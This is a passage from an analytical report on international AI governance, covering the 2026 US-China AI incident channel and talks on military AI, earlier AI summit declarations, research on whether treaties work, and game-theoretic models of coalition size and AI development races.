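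Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the governments would probably focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. Accidents may be harder to handle, because warning others about one also reveals to rivals what a company is working on. This is another example of the trade-off between transparency and security. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

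Even a well-designed channel could fail if no senior official answers it. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that the channel's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026).

On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would go further than an exchange of views, because testers in one country could use what they learned from the other.

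### The unwritten understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account is compatible with Bessent's description but much less specific.

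Bessent's wording varied within the interview. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. These are very different promises. If a general approved an air campaign and software then picked and attacked every target without further approval, that would break the first promise but not the last.

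Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, agreed with the general idea but told VOA that the limits have to be clear, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Liao also said that China's army wants AI partly to decide faster than its adversaries. A rule that makes commanders wait for a human would reduce that advantage, so the understanding could be deeper than the nuclear statement if both governments took it seriously. But without a text, it's hard to tell what would count as a violation.

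On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump separately told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. Two months earlier, he had posted that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. KJZZ reported that nobody had given details of what the new guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Meanwhile, the American government was limiting China's AI development without China's agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries. The rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

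### Why neither government has offered limits

Trump rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts as he left the White House on 26 September, just after the summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as climate change, and said that people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress. On another occasion, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

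His officials have been more open to cooperation, within limits. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Xi says the two leading AI powers have the ability and the responsibility to keep the technology under human control. He wants competition to come with more cooperation, and said the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*. China would gain more from this cooperation than the United States would, since China is behind. Roytburg reports that looser controls on chip exports were among Xi's top requests at the summit.

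Trump's remark is a reasonable argument against sharing technology but a weaker one against equal limits, because if both countries stopped where they are, the United States would still be ahead. That would give China a reason to refuse. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Each side would also want to check that the other was obeying the limits, and those checks might require the kind of openness that Trump rejects.

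There may therefore be no limits that both countries would accept at the moment, even though both would suffer from a catastrophe. Warnings about incidents are much easier to agree on, because they require little and neither side has to give up its place in the race. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

Companies face a similar problem. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

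### What larger groups of countries have agreed

A series of international summits has produced declarations of shared principles. The main texts on AI safety and governance are in the table below.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Work together to understand the risks of frontier AI |
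| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Declined | Signed | Make AI inclusive, open, safe and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Spread AI's benefits and cooperate voluntarily |

The Seoul statement came closest to setting a limit. Ministers agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if not reduced, and they wanted proposals in time for the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds.

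Britain also declined to sign in Paris, but for a different reason from the United States. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security. In his speech there, JD Vance, the American vice president, warned against too much regulation. Readers therefore can't tell from a list of countries that refused to sign whether each one found the text too strong or too weak.

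The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a binding treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the treaty exempts national security, and it lets each government decide how to deal with private companies. Governments must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, but they don't have to adopt one.

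The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, including three by Council members. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. Signing was much easier because it let governments support the treaty without yet being bound by it.

Governments have also spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. On 21 November 2026 they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. In the same week that Bessent was celebrating the Shenzhen understanding, the United States was asking for five years to reach a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding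 rules.

Britain wants to try again with a larger group, the G20 major economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Getting the G20 to agree will be difficult because the United States, a member, has already asked it not to govern AI, as Stan notes. The Compact is still only a proposal, but disclosure and independent checks would require more of governments than most of the summit declarations did.

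China has started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China promotes it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that countries must not use safety measures to deny others technology. Governments that are far behind can see a limit on frontier AI as a way to keep them behind.

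### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of the US-China channel argue that governments have to start somewhere. Sisson expects that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Analysts told CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the working groups from the September summit could help prevent disputes from escalating. Amodei presented a more ambitious sequence to the Security Council, according to Roytburg. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, without the ban or the verification.

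The Cold War offers some support for starting with a hotline. The American and Soviet governments agreed to set one up in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But the Cuban missile crisis shortly before may have caused both agreements. The two governments didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

Critics think talks can become a substitute for action. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said the three Trump-Xi summits in 2026 had achieved Beijing's goal, "which was to keep dragging things out and keep talking". He meant the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, but the AI talks fit his description fairly well. In May the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue, and in September they announced that they had established it. After the Shenzhen trip, according to KJZZ, they mostly had agreements to continue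 discussions.

The record so far doesn't clearly support either side. The promises about human control expanded from nuclear weapons in 2024 to major military operations in 2026, as supporters would predict. But the earlier promise appeared in both governments' written summaries, while the source for the later one is Bessent's account. The incident channel is new, and it would be useful even if it led to nothing else.

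The critics also need to show that the two governments would have done more without the channel. That seems unlikely for the United States, because Trump had rejected limits on AI before the September summit began. Kratsios's remark is a bigger problem for the supporters, because if American officials are determined to stop dialogue from becoming governance, a successful hotline won't be enough to change their minds.

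Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time in December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. A shared definition of an incident or an exchange of testing methods would be a better sign of progress than another promise to talk. The best evidence would be a real warning from one government that helped the other prevent harm, though both might keep it secret.

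## What do studies of many treaties find?

The AI agreements described so far are too few and too recent to compare statistically. But governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties on other subjects, and researchers have measured the effects of a small number of them. The largest attempt to combine these measurements is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). It found that only trade and finance treaties consistently worked. Among the rest, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help, though that finding rests on only two treaties. If these findings are right, most AI agreements are unlikely to succeed, because they are not about trade and contain no penalties.

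### How the study combined its results

The researchers searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

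The project began with a plan by Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, to study whether international law improves health and the conditions that shape it. They defined those conditions broadly enough to include armed conflict, trade and pollution.

These studies measured different outcomes, such as child labour, torture and emissions of nitrogen oxides, so the researchers needed a common scale. The 2016 plan was to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome normally varies. Suppose 18% of children work in countries that joined a treaty and 20% in countries that didn't, and the standard deviation across countries is 10 percentage points. The effect is then 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8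 a large one.

The team converted the results to Z-statistics instead, as Poirier and Hoffman explain. A Z-statistic is usually an estimate divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly a result can be distinguished from chance, not how large the effect is. Suppose one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 4%, with a standard error of 2 points, which gives a Z-statistic of 2. Another study finds the same 4% using four times as much data, which halves the standard error and gives a Z-statistic of 4. A third study finds that an arms treaty cut weapons purchases by 20%, but with a standard error of 20 points, so its Z-statistic is only 1. The arms treaty has the lowest Z-statistic, even though it may well have had the largest effect.

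If Hoffman and colleagues used Z-statistics in this usual sense, some of the advantage of trade treaties could come from better data. Economists have decades of records on trade between thousands of pairs of countries, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

It's also debatable whether such different results belong in one average. The 2016 plan took a deliberately "liberal" approach, which was to combine a broad range of treaties and outcomes, check how much the results varied, and look for features that explained the variation. That is a reasonable way to explore a new field, but a small average effect could hide large effects from some treaties.

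### Which treaties worked

Trade and finance treaties had consistently positive results. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, increased foreign investment and trade between industries. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, also did well on social outcomes. Poirier and Hoffman report that its effects on child labour and on migration to new member countries were among the largest intended effects in studies of social and civil liberties.

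The researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, but this doesn't mean the effect was zero. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties have either not worked or "been insufficiently studied with rigorous methods". The phrase "mostly failed" in the 2022 paper's title fits only the first possibility.

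The results for trade are less settled than the contrast suggests. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the WTO and GATT alone, which varied widely in size and were sometimes negative. *"Big" Treaties, Small Effects* (Gowa and Hicks, 2018) examined the tariff-cutting agreements that the United States made under a 1934 law and found that their effects were small. Since 71 papers have not settled the effect of one institution, 82 papers are not very many for 53 treaties.

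Selection effects, meaning differences in which governments choose to join, could also produce much of the gap between trade and human rights treaties. A government that wants to trade more has a reason to join a trade treaty, so its trade might have grown anyway. Human rights treaties may attract some of the worst offenders. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Rosendorff, 2011) models an authoritarian government that signs the convention and then openly violates it to show opponents at home how far it will go to stay in power. In this model, governments that torture heavily are more likely to sign.

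A made-up example shows how misleading it can be to compare signatories with non-signatories. Suppose that 40 of 100 governments torture heavily, and that a treaty against torture changes nobody's behaviour. If 60% of the heavy torturers sign but only 30% of the others do, 24 of the 42 signatories (57%) will be heavy torturers, compared with 16 of the 58 non-signatories (28%). The treaty would appear to have doubled the rate of heavy torture, even though it had no effect.

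The studies in the sample have conflicting results for this treaty. One found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

Good studies try to correct for selection, but political scientists disagree about how well the corrections work. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that an apparent success of international monetary law mostly reflected which governments had signed up. Beth Simmons, whose earlier work von Stein had criticized, replied with Daniel Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection is a problem but argued that a treaty can both attract governments that were likely to comply and change what they do afterwards. They also argued that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and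 that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. Combining dozens of studies doesn't settle this kind of dispute, because the average will share any bias that most of the studies have.

### The evidence on enforcement

Hoffman and colleagues looked at four ways a treaty can hold its parties to account. The table shows their results for treaties outside trade and finance, and what each way might look like in an AI agreement.

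| Feature | What it does | Possible AI version | Did treaties with it do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Parties share information | Companies publish their safety frameworks | No |
| Oversight | Someone monitors the parties | A government institute tests models | No |
| Complaint | A body rules on grievances | One company accuses another of skipping tests | No |
| Enforcement | Violators face sanctions | Fines, or expulsion from the agreement | Yes |

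Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they have enforcement mechanisms, but the sample can't support such a strong conclusion.

Yun reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties. None of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. So outside trade and finance, the researchers were comparing two environmental treaties that had enforcement mechanisms with 31 treaties that didn't, 28 of which were on other subjects.

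The statistics can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because several studies may have measured the same treaty. More measurements of the two enforced treaties can't show whether they did well because of their sanctions or because of something else they had in common. If all 33 treaties were ranked by how well they worked, there would be about a 1 in 10 chance that both enforced treaties ended up in the top third even if enforcement made no difference.

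The sample also contains no evidence on whether enforcement mechanisms help security treaties, because none of its security treaties had them. Poirier and Hoffman still include security among the areas where enforcement could make treaties more effective, which may be right but is an extrapolation from environmental treaties.

Trade and finance is the only area where the sample allows a decent comparison, with nine treaties that had enforcement mechanisms and 11 that didn't. Poirier told Nautilus that these treaties worked with or without them. This may be because a country can answer a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, whatever the treaty says. Hoffman and colleagues counted only sanctions that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. By that definition, an arms treaty has no enforcement mechanism even if both sides know that cheating would restart an arms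 race.

The definition can also be hard to apply. Down To Earth lists the European Convention on Human Rights among the treaties with negative results. That convention has a court that issues binding judgments and can order governments to pay compensation. If the convention was one of the 28, the researchers must have decided that the court didn't count as enforcement. If they had counted it, they would have had three enforced treaties instead of two, one of them with negative results.

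The finding that oversight doesn't help also needs care, because selection effects may make monitored treaties look less effective than they are. The study also covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it left out the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear weapons. Those two governments put a lot of work into inspections, and a later section discusses why. A US-China agreement on AI would fall outside the study for the same reason.

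### Small groups and early effects

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better. Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five, and suggested that their members may be more like-minded or feel more accountable to each other. Poirier and Hoffman add that large negotiations can weaken a treaty's text because it has to accommodate more positions.

Treaties from economic bodies such as the WTO had measurable effects, while treaties from UN agencies and human rights organisations did not. The subject of the treaties could also explain part of this difference, because economic bodies mostly negotiate about trade and finance, where treaties did well anyway, and the UN handles many of the harder subjects.

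The researchers also found that treaties' effects were largest when a study measured them from signing, much smaller when it measured from ratification, and absent when it measured from entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues take this to mean that treaties work mostly through persuasion and social pressure during the negotiations. This would be encouraging for AI, where most agreements never reach ratification.

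However, *Before Ratification* argues for another explanation. Governments may change their policies before they ratify because this makes other countries more likely to ratify too. Suppose a country cuts its emissions from 100 to 80 between signing and ratification, and then stays at 80. A study that starts at signing will find a 20% cut, while one that starts at ratification will find no cut. The treaty's legal force could still be the reason for the cut, since the country acted to bring the treaty into force.

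The timing result is also hard to reconcile with the result on enforcement. A treaty body cannot punish anyone until the treaty is in force, and the measured effects disappear at that point. Governments might be acting early because they expect sanctions later, but then the timing result is no longer evidence for persuasion.

### Some problems are harder than others

Researchers who study environmental agreements have asked specialists to answer the same detailed questions about many regimes, rather than combining published statistics. A regime is an agreement together with the rules and organisations that develop around it. The Oslo-Seattle project covered 14 regimes, and the International Regimes Database covered 23.

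*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared the two and concluded that regimes do make a difference. This seems to contradict Hoffman and colleagues, but the studies used different tests. A specialist can credit a regime with some improvement even when a statistical study would find nothing significant. A specialist who has spent years on a regime may also overrate it, and may decide that a problem was easy only after seeing governments solve it.

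The Oslo-Seattle researchers first looked at how difficult each problem was. They call a problem benign if each country has good reasons of its own to do what the group needs, as when everyone needs to agree on a technical standard. They call it malign if countries gain by leaving the work to others, or if their interests conflict. River pollution is a typical case, because the upstream country benefits from dumping waste that flows to the country downstream. The project found that regimes were less effective on malign problems, and did especially badly when the problem was also poorly understood.

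Some of the pattern in Hoffman and colleagues' results may have a simpler explanation, which is that trade is an easier problem for treaties to solve. A government usually has exporters at home who want foreign tariffs lowered and will complain if they aren't. A government that tortures its opponents has no comparable reason to want an effective treaty against torture. If trade is easier, then copying the terms of trade treaties into an AI agreement won't necessarily make it as successful.

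Breitmeier and colleagues also linked effectiveness to how well people understand the problem, how power is distributed, how demanding the rules are and how the parties make decisions. Underdal had argued earlier that if every party has to agree, the rules can go no further than the least ambitious party will accept. Majority voting avoids this, but it may achieve little if the countries that lose a vote can leave. Breitmeier and colleagues therefore looked at how conditions work in combination, as well as at each condition's separate effect.

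The importance of knowledge is hard to reconcile with Hoffman and colleagues' finding that transparency doesn't help. The effect of information may depend on what it is about. A routine report on who has complied may change nothing if everyone already knows, but new information can change what governments want. Kalfagianni and Young write that in the negotiations over mercury, the UN Environment Programme helped persuade many reluctant governments by giving them new information, more about matters such as trade than about how serious the problem was.

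Kalfagianni and Young think designers should fit each agreement to its problem rather than follow standard prescriptions. They accept that this approach may never produce rules that hold for many treaties. That makes their view hard to test, since a supporter can always explain a failure by saying the design didn't fit.

Larger datasets don't necessarily help. In *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, Adipudi and Kim (2024) modelled 378 environmental agreements, far more than 14 or 23. But their formula assumes that a system for exchanging information adds exactly as much to an agreement's capacity as an enforcement mechanism does, and that more members always help. Adipudi and Kim drew these assumptions from earlier research and say they need scrutiny. Because these effects are built into the formula, we can't use the model to test whether Hoffman and colleagues are wrong.

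Rakhyun Kim, the co-author of that model, and Peter Bridgewater are less positive than Breitmeier and colleagues. They argue that most environmental treaties have not been effective, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. They point to the talks on a plastics treaty, which collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text. Studies of existing treaties leave out failures like this one, so they probably make hard problems look easier to solve than they are.

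### What a drafter can infer

A drafter can be fairly confident that signing an agreement won't by itself change what the parties do. Hoffman and colleagues' study has many weaknesses, but if treaties usually had large effects outside trade, researchers would probably have found more of them.

Some AI problems will probably also be much easier to solve by agreement than others, though this is less certain. Two companies that warn each other about a newly discovered jailbreak both gain. A limit on how capable their models can be is closer to the worst case in the Oslo-Seattle project, because each company gains if only the other slows down, and experts disagree about how large the danger is. A text that works well for warnings may therefore fail completely for limits. More research on the danger could make limits easier to agree on, but only if it shows the parties that they have more to lose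 than they thought.

These studies offer only weak evidence for adding sanctions. Results from two environmental treaties don't show whether a fine would keep an AI company honest, let alone whether a sanction would restrain the United States or China. Dropping inspections because oversight "doesn't work" would be a worse mistake than adding sanctions on this evidence, since the study left out the nuclear agreements that most resemble a deal between two rival powers.

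Drafters could make the next study better than this one by having the parties to an AI agreement record what they were already doing before they signed, such as how long they tested each model and who outside the company could examine it. Researchers could then compare the parties' later behaviour with that record.

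## Does it matter how many parties there are and how equal they are?

Treaties among small groups tended to do better in Hoffman and colleagues' data, though the data couldn't show why. A possible explanation from game theory is that each extra party makes it more tempting to leave the work to the others. Equality matters because equal rivals can accept the same limit and stay equal, whereas a rival who is ahead could lose its lead.

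### Why big agreements unravel

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what an agreement can achieve when no outside authority can enforce it. A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the argument.

In a simple example, ten equal parties can each take a safety measure. A party that takes it loses 10 points, and every party, including that one, gains 3. No party will act alone, because it would lose 10 points and gain only 3. But if all ten act, each gains 30 points and loses 10, for a net gain of 20.

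Now suppose *k* parties sign an agreement and do whatever is best for the signatories as a group. Each signatory gets 3*k* − 10 if they all act, so acting is worthwhile only if at least four parties sign. With four signatories, each gains 2 points, and each of the six outsiders gains 12 without acting.

An agreement of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop acting, because continuing would lose them a point each, and the leaver drops from 2 points to 0. An outsider who joins drops from 12 points to 5. In any larger agreement, the others keep acting if one member leaves, because they still gain by it, so the leaver saves 10 points and loses only 3. The agreement therefore stays at four members and produces 80 points in total, compared with 200 under full cooperation.

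Changing the benefit of the measure gives an awkward result.

| Benefit to each party when one party acts | Parties that join | Total gain from the stable agreement | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 points | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 points | 2 | 100 | 500 |

Everyone joins when the agreement is barely worth having, because it would be worthless if even one party left. When there is a lot to gain, a few parties find it worthwhile to act by themselves, and the others leave it to them. Cooperation is often harder when it would achieve more, a general pattern that Barrett calls "depressing" in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*.

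In Barrett's own version, countries choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. In his ten-country example, published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, three countries join and achieve about 12% of the improvement that full cooperation would bring. The number of members depends heavily on the assumed costs and benefits, and in one version it can be anything from none to all. Across versions, though, an agreement can do little when there are many countries. With 100 parties in the simplified example, still only four would join, and they would achieve 4% of the possible gain.

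How many parties stay in an agreement also depends on what each expects to happen if it leaves. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of research on this. Economists who assume, like Barrett, that the remaining members adjust and carry on usually find stable agreements of two to four countries. Others assume that any departure would make the whole agreement collapse, and they find that everyone stays in. Neither assumption seems to fit all AI agreements. If Meta left the White House Accord, the other five signatories might well continue, but if China left a two-country limit on frontier models, the United States almost certainly wouldn't keep to it.

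Cheating is also easier to punish in two-party agreements. Barrett points out that the parties to a treaty can always renegotiate after someone cheats, which tempts them to forgive the cheater. With two parties, the cheater can make amends by complying alone for a while, and the victim has no reason to end this early because it benefits from the cheater's compliance. With three or more, the victims may have to stop cooperating with each other to punish the cheater, which gives them more reason to forgive it.

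### Can a treaty insist on enough members?

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it. In the ten-party example without such a clause, a party that expects the other nine to act gets 27 points by staying out and 20 by joining. With a minimum of ten, it would get nothing by staying out, because the agreement would never start.

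This works only if the other nine would really give up if the tenth refused to sign. But those nine could gain 17 points each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the tenth party knows this, so it may hold out anyway. The same problem affects every minimum from five upwards. A minimum of four is credible, because three parties would lose by going ahead, but four parties would have joined without the clause.

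*International Climate Change Agreements*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, concludes that the threat in a minimum-participation clause isn't credible in the vast majority of cases. Treaties usually end up with more members than the minimum, so the clause can't be what keeps the last few in. The clause may still help countries coordinate, since each can ratify without worrying that it will be the only one. Dropping the clause also requires a new negotiation, which probably makes the threat slightly more credible.

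Even countries that don't intend to sign a treaty often support a minimum number of signatories. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) offer an explanation in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*. In their model, countries first set the minimum and then decide whether to join, and a binding minimum produces an agreement among some of them. Outsiders might like this because, in the example, each would get 21 points instead of 12 if a minimum of seven held.

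The threat to abandon an agreement if anyone stays out could be more credible for AI than for pollution. A country that cuts its emissions still gets cleaner air if its neighbour does nothing, but a company that pauses development while a rival carries on may lose its customers, or the whole race, to that rival. The other companies would therefore have good reason to abandon the pause, so a holdout couldn't count on them to continue it. But the threat also gives every frontier developer, including the most reckless, a veto over the pause.

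The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals used stronger incentives. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave money to developing countries that joined. The IPCC notes that the trade restrictions are widely seen as a major reason almost every country joined. Barrett thinks the threat to restrict trade was credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members (known as leakage). The restrictions protected members' own industries as well as the ozone layer.

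### How a race affects safety

In Barrett's analysis, those outside an agreement only fail to help. In AI, they may also compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

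The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Suppose that there are *n* teams and that one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount. For each unit it cuts, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a greater risk of causing a disaster, but this matters only if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The two effects balance when

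*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the level of safety. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less reason to protect the outcome in which it wins.

The table below gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
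|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These numbers illustrate the model's three main results: the risk rises with the number of teams, with enmity and, more surprisingly, with information. They aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* or *e*. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so the leader is less careful when the second team is close behind.

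There are exceptions. If *μ* falls to 1, so that cutting corners matters more, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 42% chance when both know everything. If *μ* is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

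The results depend heavily on three of the assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The teams also choose their precautions once and can't react to each other afterwards. Later researchers have relaxed all three assumptions.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which luck plays a part. A state that is half a point ahead might have a 62% chance of winning if luck matters a lot, and a 99% chance if the race is highly decisive. They find that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races. Rivals tend to take fewer risks when they learn that they are far apart, but cut their precautions drastically when they learn that they are close. The first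 effect is larger unless small leads settle the race. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Patience, faster safety research and a higher risk of disaster all make the firms more likely to pace themselves. But faster safety research alone isn't enough, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews recent work of this kind, reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

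The claim that ignorance makes a race safer hasn't held up well, but the claim that more teams make it more dangerous has held up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. However, all of these results are theoretical. An agreement with few parties doesn't create a race with few teams, since companies outside it are still racing.

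### What a leader wants

The race models suggest that close rivals have the most to gain from an agreement. These rivals may also find it easier to divide the benefits. For example, two countries might race for a technology worth 100 points to whoever gets it first, with a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. By cooperating, they could avoid the disaster and share the full 100 points.

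If the countries are evenly matched, racing is worth 40 points to each, so both will accept an even split of 50. But if one has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 64 points to it and 16 to the other, so the leader will refuse an even split. A deal is still possible, because both countries gain if the leader gets between 64 and 84 points, but the terms have to be unequal.

Disagreement about the size of the lead can make a deal even harder to reach. If the leader thinks it has an 80% chance and the laggard thinks the race is even, the leader wants at least 64 points and the laggard at least 40. Together they want at least 104 points, so no deal can satisfy both, even though they agree about the risk of disaster.

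A limit that applies equally to both countries can favour either one. A shared ceiling lets the country that is behind catch up, while a freeze at current levels keeps the leader ahead. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that arms control doesn't require rough parity, partly because a leader can use it to preserve an advantage. A disadvantaged state may dislike the terms but prefer them to having no agreement.

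Their examples include the Treaty of Versailles, which made Germany disarm after the First World War, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. These show that countries sign unequal agreements, but they give less reason to expect that countries will keep them, since Germany rearmed and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. In both cases, the weaker side was under far more pressure than the United States can easily put on China.

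Side payments are another way to make an unequal deal acceptable, but they help surprisingly little in the simplified ten-party example. The four members could try to recruit a fifth, which would lose 7 points by joining. Each of the four would gain 3 points from the fifth's measure, so they could pay 1.75 points each to cover its loss and still come out ahead. But with five members, any of the original four could leave without stopping the others and would get 12 points instead of 3.25, so recruiting the fifth removes their reason to stay.

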